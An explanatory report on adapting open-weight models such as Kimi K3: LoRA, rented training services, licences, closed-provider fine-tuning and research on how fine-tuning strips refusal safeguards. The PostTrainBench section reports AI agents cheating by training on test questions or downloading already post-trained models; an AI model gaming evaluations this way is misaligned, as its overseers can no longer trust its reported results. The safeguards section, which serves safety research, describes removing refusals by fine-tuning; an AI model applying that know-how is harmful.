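The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a square matrix W in a model whose internal vectors have 7,168 numbers, as K3's do. The matrix contains 7,168 × 7,168, or about 51.4 million, weights. LoRA leaves them all unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

B has 7,168 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 7,168 columns, and γ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. The number r is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, A and B together contain

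2 × 7,168 × 16 = 229,376

numbers, or 0.45% as many as W. The software needs gradients and running averages only for these. B starts as all zeros, so training begins with exactly the original model.

The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but LoRA cannot set its entries independently. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row. A rank-1 adapter could add (3, 4) to the first row of a small matrix and (6, 8) to the second, but not (3, 4) and (6, 9). At rank 16, each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows.

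Training an adapter saves more memory than computation, since the model still has to process every token with its original weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts the computation at about 67% of what full fine-tuning needs. The original weights also have to fit in memory. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

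On the day Kimi K3 was released, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reported training an adapter for it with reinforcement learning on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, as many as Moonshot recommends for serving the model. The engineers used a 4-bit copy of K3 to generate attempts and a 16-bit copy for training. Most of the memory alternated between the two copies, and only the adapter was transferred from one to the other.

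After 12 hours of training on mathematics with a rank-32 adapter, K3 solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, up from 13. The run shows that the software worked, but the training may not have made K3 much better at mathematics. The test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, and K3 tends to reason at length, so the model may mostly have learned to finish sooner.

### Where adapters are good enough

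Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, trying a range of learning rates for each method. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the dataset contained more than the adapter could store, and sometimes when each update used a large batch of examples.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines had expected this because a reward contains so little information. A right-or-wrong grade gives the model at most one bit per attempt. One experiment had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million adjustable numbers. Even a score out of 50, like those from Harvey's longer rubrics, contains fewer than six bits.

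However, the reinforcement learning experiments used mathematics problems and models with about 8 billion parameters. Tenet is evidence that an adapter can improve K3 on long legal tasks, but it is not evidence that an adapter improves K3 as much as full fine-tuning would.

The adapter's position also matters. Early users of LoRA often adapted only the attention layers. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics and on sorting requests by what the user wanted, then checked how much general ability it had lost.

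| Part adapted | Average score on the trained tasks | Change on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 61.7% | −10.4 points |
| Experts only | 68.6% | −3.3 points |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 points |

Adapting only the attention layers was worse on both measures. Thinking Machines had found the same weakness and showed that raising the rank of the attention adapters did not fix it. Li and colleagues also tried a rank-1 adapter on the weights of every expert. With this adapter, the models scored 68.5% on the trained tasks and did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than before training.

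A company with a few thousand practice tasks can therefore use adapters and expect to lose little performance. A company that wants to continue pretraining on a large body of text, as Cursor did before it trained Composer 2, has a much stronger reason to pay for full fine-tuning.

### Renting the training

Companies without a cluster can rent a complete training setup. Thinking Machines sells one called Tinker, the start-up Prime Intellect sells one called Lab, and Fireworks AI sells training alongside its model hosting.

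| Service | What the customer can train | How the customer pays | What the customer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Adapters | Per token | A training program, data and rewards |
| Fireworks, shared machines | Adapters | Per token | A training program, data and rewards |
| Fireworks, dedicated machines | Adapters or all the weights | Per GPU-hour | The same, after a consultation |
| Lab | Adapters | Per token | An environment, a grader and a settings file |

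Tinker's customers write the training program in Python, choose the examples and decide how to turn rewards into updates, while Thinking Machines runs the calculations on its own hardware. Lab does more of the work for the customer. Prime Intellect says the customer submits a short settings file, and the service runs the model's attempts, grades them and trains the adapter.

Renting can be cheap. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has as many parameters as K3. The company charged $6 per million tokens for text the model read, $25 for text it wrote and $32 for training. The 12-hour mathematics run on K3 had 60 steps with 64 attempts each, none longer than 4,096 tokens. At these prices, a run of that size would cost at most about $900, plus a little for the prompts.

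Agents cost much more because they process their earlier work again at every turn. Suppose an attempt has 100 turns and ends with 100,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. Tinker charges $1.20 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and cached.

| Part of the bill for one attempt | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new text from the tools | 50,000 | $0.30 |
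| Rereading earlier text | 5,000,000 | $6.00 |
| Writing | 50,000 | $1.25 |
| Training on the whole attempt | 100,000 | $3.20 |
| Total | | $10.75 |

Ten thousand such attempts would cost about $108,000. They would cost about $5,000 with Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model that uses about a sixth as many parameters per token. Prime Intellect's *Models and Pricing* sensibly advises customers to start with the smallest model that can complete the task, since finding a faulty reward costs much less with a smaller model.

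NVIDIA published a worked example on Lab that takes about five minutes to set up. In it, the company's Nemotron 3 Nano model went from 7 correct answers to 29 on 32 held-out mathematics problems. Because the run was so short, much of the gain probably came from using the tools and answer format properly, but it would still be useful to a customer with a similar problem.

Customers give up some control in return for this convenience. On the shared services they can only train adapters, and only for models the company offers. They can't rewrite the training system the way Applied Compute did to fit K3 into memory. Full fine-tuning is harder to arrange. Fireworks AI requires a consultation first (*Own your intelligence*), and in early 2026 it offered full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5 only as a private preview with a waiting list (*Kimi K2.5 is Live on Fireworks*).

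The company can also withdraw a model. Thinking Machines retired K2.5 from Tinker on 12 July 2026, less than six months after Moonshot released it. A month earlier, it had dropped many other models, including six Llama models. A customer midway through a K2.5 project would have had to move to another model or host.

Such a customer is still better off than one who depends on a closed model. Lab lets people download their adapters, and since the original weights are public, they can take an adapter to any host that supports it. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* explains that many adapters can share one copy of K3's weights, so each extra adapter costs the host almost nothing to keep available. An adapter for an unpopular model is harder to move, because its owner may have to rent a whole cluster to run it.

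### Is there an open recipe?

Running the training independently requires software as well as accelerators. Lambert wrote in May 2026 that there was no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. He also doubted whether Tinker and Lab, which are only partly open, could sustain the sharing that an open ecosystem depends on.

Moonshot released MoonEP and AgentENV with K3, but they provided only part of what an outsider needs to fine-tune the model. The outsider also needs a program that collects the model's attempts, calculates updates and sends the new weights back to the machines producing the next attempts.

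Miles, an open-source program from the company RadixArk, does all of this. It was available before K3's release, as PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) shows, and it ran the first K3 adapter training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains how the program handles problems that large laboratories used to solve privately. Like Cursor's system, Miles makes the trainer use the same experts that produced an attempt. It also discards attempts generated by weights that are too old, and can discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

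RadixArk also used Miles to train GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, to complete programming tasks in a terminal. On 64 GB300s, a typical update took 263 seconds, so 100 updates would take a little over seven hours. These times don't measure how much the model improved. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes how other developers used Miles for both reinforcement learning stages of a smaller model.

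*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, unrelated to Moonshot's K2, whose developers trained separate specialists in each field and then merged their weights. The merge took only a few minutes. Each specialist needed less computing power than a model trained on everything at once, and different teams could train them on different clusters. This method could suit universities or small companies that want to cooperate but don't have one large cluster between them.

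By autumn 2026, Lambert's remark was out of date for software. It still applied to the full recipe, because the tasks and graders used to train the leading models remained mostly private.

The software for fine-tuning K3 arrived sooner than some people expected. A week before Moonshot released the weights, Lambert said in *Open models recap*, a discussion with Brand, that he thought it might take an extra month before people could train the model further at scale. People could train adapters on the day of the release, and Applied Compute published its account of full fine-tuning 32 days later.

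### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

Another obstacle is expertise, since someone has to choose the data, write the code and notice when a training run goes wrong. PostTrainBench (Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do this work. The agent has ten hours on one H100 processor to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark. It chooses its own method and can search the web, collect data and run experiments.

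In the original paper, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the base models averaged 51.1%. Agents did better on some narrow goals. One trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that was already post-trained.

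Moonshot AI published newer scores with K3 in July 2026:

| Agent's model | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4 |

Agents had closed much of the gap with professional developers within months, and the second-best of them was an open-weight model. Their scores are only roughly comparable, because Moonshot tested K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol itself, on Nvidia H20 processors instead of H100s, and took the other scores from the benchmark's official results. The H20 is much slower at training, so the three scores Moonshot measured may be too low.

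PostTrainBench uses models with a few billion parameters, and an agent that can fine-tune one of those might still waste a lot of money on K3. But Tinker and Lab handle most of what changes with model size, such as dividing the model among accelerators. A company could reasonably let an agent experiment on a small model and have an engineer check the results before paying for a large run. The company would still need reliable graders, because an agent that cheats on a public benchmark can also exploit a badly written reward.

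### Who adapts models on Hugging Face

Two large studies of Hugging Face show what people do with released weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders had named. Some models had long lines of descendants because people fine-tuned models that others had already fine-tuned.

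Descendants of multilingual models tended to support only English. Descendants also had shorter documentation than their parents, and it more often came from a template. Licences tended to become more permissive, even when the parent's licence did not allow this, so someone who downloads a model several generations down may see terms that the uploader had no right to offer.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost much of their dominance to Chinese companies, community organisations and unaffiliated developers. A new layer of developers also appeared between the laboratories and the users. They compress released models to run on cheaper hardware, or adapt them for purposes such as making a particular style of image.

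These developers widen access, since far more people can run a compressed model than the original. But they also know less about the models they work with, as the share of downloaded models that disclosed something about their training data fell from 79.3% to 39% over the period. Developers can compress a model without this information, but they need it to check whether the model was trained on the test they use to measure an improvement.

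Both studies miss an important group, the businesses that fine-tune models privately. Cursor and Harvey, for example, have not published the weights of Composer 2 or Tenet, so neither model would appear in a family tree on Hugging Face. The site is a good record only of the hobbyists, researchers and companies that share their work. Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times.

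### What the Kimi licences allow

Moonshot lets anyone fine-tune K2.5 and K3 and sell the result, subject to conditions that mainly affect large businesses. K2.5's licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot wrote a new, stricter licence for K3, which some accounts wrongly describe as a modified MIT licence too.

K2.5's licence adds one condition to the MIT text, which a commenter quotes in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its interface must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The condition also covers products built on derivative models. Moonshot AI used the same clause for K2 Thinking, with that model's name in place of K2.5's.

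Cursor did not mention K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. The clause required Cursor to display that name if the product earned more than $20 million a month, unless Cursor's commercial agreement with Moonshot replaced that condition.

K3's licence keeps both thresholds for displaying the name and adds another rule, also with a figure of $20 million but over a different period:

| Condition in K3's licence | Who must meet it |
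|---|---|
| Display "Kimi K3" prominently in the product | Anyone whose commercial product uses K3 or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use | Any business that sells model access or fine-tuning as a service, if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months |

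The second rule applies at much lower revenue, since $20 million a month is $240 million a year. It also counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, not just income from K3, so a supermarket chain that opened a small K3 fine-tuning service would need an agreement before its first sale.

Moonshot AI defines such a service as one that gives outsiders "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes products that use the model only within particular features or a harness. A legal assistant like Tenet is probably excluded, but a service that lets customers train K3 on their own data is not.

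Neither rule applies to internal use, so a bank can fine-tune K3 for its own staff without an agreement, whatever its revenue. But the licence defines internal use narrowly enough to exclude giving customers the model's answers. If the bank does that, it must display the name if the product is large enough.

Moonshot also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified inference partner. Most companies may rely on this exemption, since few can run K3 themselves. The licence does not specify whether the exemption covers a customer who trains an adapter with one company and then runs it with a certified partner. A business in that position would be wise to ask Moonshot before launching a product.

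## What can be built on a closed model

A business that doesn't want to rent a training cluster or depend on Moonshot's licence can build on a closed model. It can write instructions for the model, connect it to documents and tools, and sometimes pay the provider to fine-tune it. Amodei said in 2025 that closed providers were increasingly selling services that people would otherwise want the weights for. Since then, OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, have reduced the fine-tuning they sell, and only Google has expanded what it offers.

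### Fine-tuning through the provider

The customer of a provider-run service uploads examples or a grader, and the provider trains the model and hosts the result.

OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. In July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, but they already have little reason to start one. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version, on 14 January, so a model trained on 5 January will last nine days.

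OpenAI scheduled reinforcement fine-tuning to end earlier. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company offered this method only on o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the end date for that model and its fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI told developers that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). A year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit and a standard model to a store-bought one.

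Anthropic offered less fine-tuning to begin with. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model that customers can fine-tune, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Amazon stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for that model in March 2026 and shut it down in September in the region where customers could train it.

Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models in October and a fourth in November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It also offers preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers marked better and worse, and reinforcement learning on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

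| Provider | Newest models open to fine-tuning, late November 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for existing active customers | Supervised and preference |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Supervised on all four, reinforcement on 3.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | None on Amazon's service | – |

Google's reinforcement learning lets a customer combine up to 16 reward functions, including exact matches, custom Python code and a Gemini model that grades against a rubric, so a law firm could write criteria like Harvey's. But in the training Google Cloud describes, the model answers a prompt and the reward functions score the answer. It does not describe training on long sessions in the customer's own product, like Cursor's. Google's methods also don't include continued pretraining.

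Customers also cannot fine-tune Google's best models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November and announced no fine-tuning for any of them. A customer who wants to fine-tune a Google model must therefore start from a weaker one.

### What the provider keeps

Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the service trains LoRA adapters and runs them on Google's servers. Even a customer who obtained an adapter could not use it without Gemini's weights, whereas a customer with a K3 adapter can move it to another host.

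The provider also sets the price. Google charges 1.5 times the base price to run fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3 and later models. On Amazon's service, a model's developer can raise its price in the last months before the model is retired, while customers are moving away from it. Harvey, like Cursor, was paying its rivals. The Next Web notes that Harvey spent years paying OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for each request before it trained Tenet.

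Usage policy can affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Google lets companies label each request with an anonymous code that identifies the end user, which helps Google act against one abuser instead of suspending the company's whole project. Only organisations that Google has approved can use the versions of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity restrictions.

A model's retirement date matters most to customers who have paid to fine-tune it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* guarantees the model's availability only until 19 May 2027, a year after its release. In a forum post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer running a live service asked whether the service would stop when Google retired the base model in October 2026, and whether Google would offer fine-tuning on a newer Pro model. Google then released fine-tuning only for the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite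 lines. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Prompts, retrieval and the harness

Many improvements need no training. A developer can put instructions and worked examples in the prompt, test the result within minutes and undo a mistake by deleting a line. Google advises customers to start with prompting, and to consider fine-tuning if errors persist and they have at least 100 labelled examples.

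The usual economic argument for fine-tuning is that a trained model no longer needs a long prompt. Google's surcharge weakens it. If a prompt has L tokens before training and S tokens afterwards, the customer saves money on the prompt only when

1.5 × S < L

which means that training must remove more than a third of it. The customer also pays half as much again for every token the model writes, so in practice the cut has to be larger.

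Retrieval supplies facts to a model by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adding them to the prompt. A law firm can quickly replace an outdated precedent in the collection without retraining the model, and the model can cite the passage it used.

A better harness can also raise a model's score without training, as Harvey's apparently did for K3 on Mercor's legal tasks. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks developers have split into a few companies, such as Cursor, that train models more than ever, and everyone else, who improve the harness. This account of where the work is going fits OpenAI's decision, although Arize benefits from it. But training can add gains that a harness alone doesn't, as Composer 2's lead over K2.5 in Cursor's harness showed.

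### An open worker and a closed adviser

Fireworks AI's *Open-source agents with frontier advisors* (3 June 2026) compares training with harness work on 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. In one set-up, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 did the work and could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice at any point. It did so 0.83 times per task on average, usually when checking a draft, and did more work in response.

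| Model | Tasks passed, out of 100 | Average share of criteria met | Cost of the 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 advised by Opus 4.7 | 18 | – | $368 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |

The differences in cost are much more convincing than the differences in quality. Fireworks AI gives a standard error of about 2.5 tasks for each score. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is

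√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5

so a lead of four tasks over Opus could easily be chance. Opus also met the largest share of criteria among the models with a published average. A lawyer who has to correct every draft anyway might prefer its work to that of the fine-tuned Kimi, which passed one more task but left more to fix in the average document.

Fireworks AI sells this kind of training and hosts the open models, so it had an interest in the result. Its cost figures are estimates based on list prices and exclude training. At these prices, the fine-tuned Kimi saves $8.70 per task compared with Opus, so a company that spent $50,000 on training would need to run about 5,700 tasks to recover that cost. Building on an open model doesn't guarantee low costs. Tenet costs $5.92 per task, more than the GLM and Opus pair, though the two were tested on different tasks.

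In a later experiment with Opus 4.8, Fireworks AI tested whether the gain came from the closed model or just from a second look. The worker was GLM-5.2, and the reviewer read its work once before it finished:

| Tasks completed | No reviewer | Reviewed by GLM-5.2 | Reviewed by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 59% | 58% | 66% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76% | 72% | 80% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 12% | 12% | 16% |

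The stronger model evidently added something that GLM could not add by checking its own work. Fireworks AI reported only one open reviewer, GLM-5.2, so its conclusion that the reviewer has to be a frontier model is too strong.

Neither experiment with an adviser changed GLM's weights. A company could copy the set-up by calling both models over the internet, and a cheap closed model might do the worker's job as well. Publishing the weights helped because hosts could compete to sell GLM cheaply. Only fine-tuning Kimi required access to the weights. Fireworks AI ran Kimi K2.6 on benchmark tasks outside the test, kept the attempts that passed and trained the model on them, which raised its score from 11 to 15 and its running costs by $9.

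### Stronger models and steady upgrades

A company that builds on closed models gets the strongest models available and doesn't have to buy accelerators. Companies can now train open models without buying accelerators too. Tinker and Lab train them on rented machines, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a similar service for gpt-oss and several Qwen models. Access to the strongest models is still an advantage of building on closed models, and it grows with every release. A customer of Google could have moved to a new Gemini 4 model four times in five weeks, mostly by changing the model name in its software and rerunning its tests.

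Harvey has already abandoned a custom model because of such upgrades. Before Tenet, it worked with OpenAI on a model specialised in law. According to Sacra's investor research, *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic then beat the custom model on Harvey's own benchmark. Harvey began sending each task to whichever outside model suited it best.

The same thing could happen to models that Harvey trains from open weights. In Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, a fine-tuned GLM-5.1 met 91.3% of the legal benchmark's criteria, more than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Within months, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% on a revised version of the test, though Harvey had not trained it on legal work. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a developer has little time to recover the cost of a specialised model.

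Harvey is better placed to respond now than it was the first time, because it owns its environments and graders and can use them to train the next good open model as soon as the weights are out. A company with the same environments and graders but a closed base model has to wait for the provider to allow fine-tuning on a newer model, and OpenAI has stopped allowing that.

### Training on a closed model's answers

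A company could try to combine the advantages of open and closed models by training an open model on a closed model's best outputs. Reuters reported in November 2026 that this practice, called distillation, is common and not illegal in itself, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors. OpenAI now has its own model for law, so a company like Harvey would struggle to argue that it does not compete with OpenAI.

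The restriction is easy to run into with the adviser set-up, because GLM's records of its work include Opus's advice. Training GLM on those records so that it no longer needed an adviser would mean training it on Opus's output. Fireworks AI avoided this problem by training Kimi on its own successful attempts. A company can also use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows this, as Thinking Machines did with K2.5.

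Providers will sell permission to train smaller models using their closed ones. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* lets approved customers train Gemini 2.5 Flash on the output of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, including its private reasoning, but the trained model stays on Google's platform. Apple got much better terms. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* relays a report that Apple can run Gemini in its own data centres and build smaller models from it.

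Distillation is the same technique whether or not the provider permits it, so the political dispute is about permission and scale. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats limits on chip exports. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, some of the ability that Cursor and Harvey got from open weights came from closed models, and providers that stop distillation will also slow the development of the open models that such companies build on.

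### When access ends

A customer can lose access to a closed model without breaking any rules. According to an October article in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. For those 19 days, contracts and notice periods did not help businesses that had built products on either model.

How much a business loses when a closed model becomes unavailable depends on whether it built around the model or fine-tuned it. Prompts, document collections, tests and harnesses belong to the customer, who can move them to another provider's model, though some prompts will need rewriting. Without Opus, the legal agent in Fireworks AI's test could still run on GLM alone, passing perhaps 12 tasks instead of 18. A customer who lost access to a fine-tuned Gemini would have only the training examples and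 would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

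## What fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Nobody can take downloaded weights away from a business that relies on them, but nobody can take them away from a criminal either.

The provider of a closed model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for abuse and bans customers. Most of these safeguards depend on controlling access, as explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. A developer that publishes weights cannot see what people ask their copies to do, and it cannot update or recall those copies.

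The main safeguard left is refusal training, and users can change the weights that contain it. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is usually easier than fine-tuning it to be better at a task such as drafting contracts, because refusal training teaches a model to withhold an ability without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards. Many people don't need to do any fine-tuning themselves, because others have published versions of popular models without refusals. In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such models in a pilot test of how terrorists could misuse them.

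### Accidental damage

Well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data. They mostly trained adapters, but also trained all the weights of two models. In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

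The result depended heavily on the data. For the seven models in the main experiment, each trained three times on each dataset with adapters, the counts were:

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 |
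| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

One Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to write a plan, but after training on the same amount of school mathematics, it still refused. A likely reason is that instruction datasets such as Alpaca consist almost entirely of examples in which the model complies with the request.

However, a company can't assume that narrow data is safe. The three mathematics runs that did harm all used the same Olmo model, and they raised its compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions could end up 26 points apart. Training all the weights weakened safeguards more than training adapters did. The Llama model complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at first. After training on the three instruction datasets, it complied with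 34% to 59% when only adapters were trained and 54% to 84% when all the weights were.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in all 138 models, so fine-tuning had not erased the distinction, although a probe cannot show how a model uses it. Just before the answer began, however, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones, especially in the models that had become most compliant. A repair might only need to reconnect the distinction to refusal, not reteach the model what is harmful.

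The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning weakened the refusals of Composer 2 or Tenet. Fine-tuning a closed model can also weaken its refusals, but the provider can keep its filters on the fine-tuned model. A company that runs the weights itself has to test the refusals again and supply any filters.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training leaves the underlying ability in place, so a developer can instead try to prevent the model from acquiring that ability. An attacker can bring out much less from a model that was never trained on text about a subject. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, tested this approach with biological knowledge.

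The filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for terms that a language model had collected from about 24,000 documents on the risky subjects. About 8% of pretraining documents contained at least two of the terms and were flagged. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep those that were only ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

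The researchers pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every flagged document without running the classifier, because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

The researchers measured the effect with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

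The filtered models had much less knowledge of the risky subjects and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated benchmarks. On the version of the test without answer options, they scored no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best safeguards added later. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

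However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining, and the attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors. Cursor added knowledge to K2.5 by continuing its pretraining. A well-funded attacker with enough text could presumably do the same to a filtered model.

The more immediate weakness is that a model can use information supplied in its prompt, even if it never learned that information in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract with a question about it, the models answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who can search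 for the information already has it, so the model adds less. This argument is more reassuring for a single fact than for a task that requires combining many documents.

Removing only part of the biology data from pretraining may do little to reduce a model's biology ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it pretrained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without the same cut. Outsiders can check what a developer's filter missed only if they have the full training data.

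### Putting risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who design vaccines. A developer could pretrain a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that produces both versions in one training run. This is the research that Amodei mentioned in his July statement. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

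Each layer of a language model includes a large block of weights that transforms one token's internal values at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a small module for each risky subject. If h is the input, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training data is a virology paper, the software runs the core and the virology module together. In the main experiment, it updated the module every time but the core only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. On ordinary text, the software updated the core, and about one time in five it also switched on a random module so that the core would learn to work with or without one. Switching off the virology module (setting its m to 0) removes most of what the model learned about virology. A developer could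 delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it for approved users of its own service.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of the model. To measure what remained after they switched a module off, they compared the model with a standard one trained on everything:

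compute ratio = standard model's training needed to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

When every document had a correct subject label, GRAM did about as well as filtering. When only half had labels, the ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM removed much more. Filtering left the unlabelled virology papers in the training data. The researchers think a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs similar unlabelled text. This would be an advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

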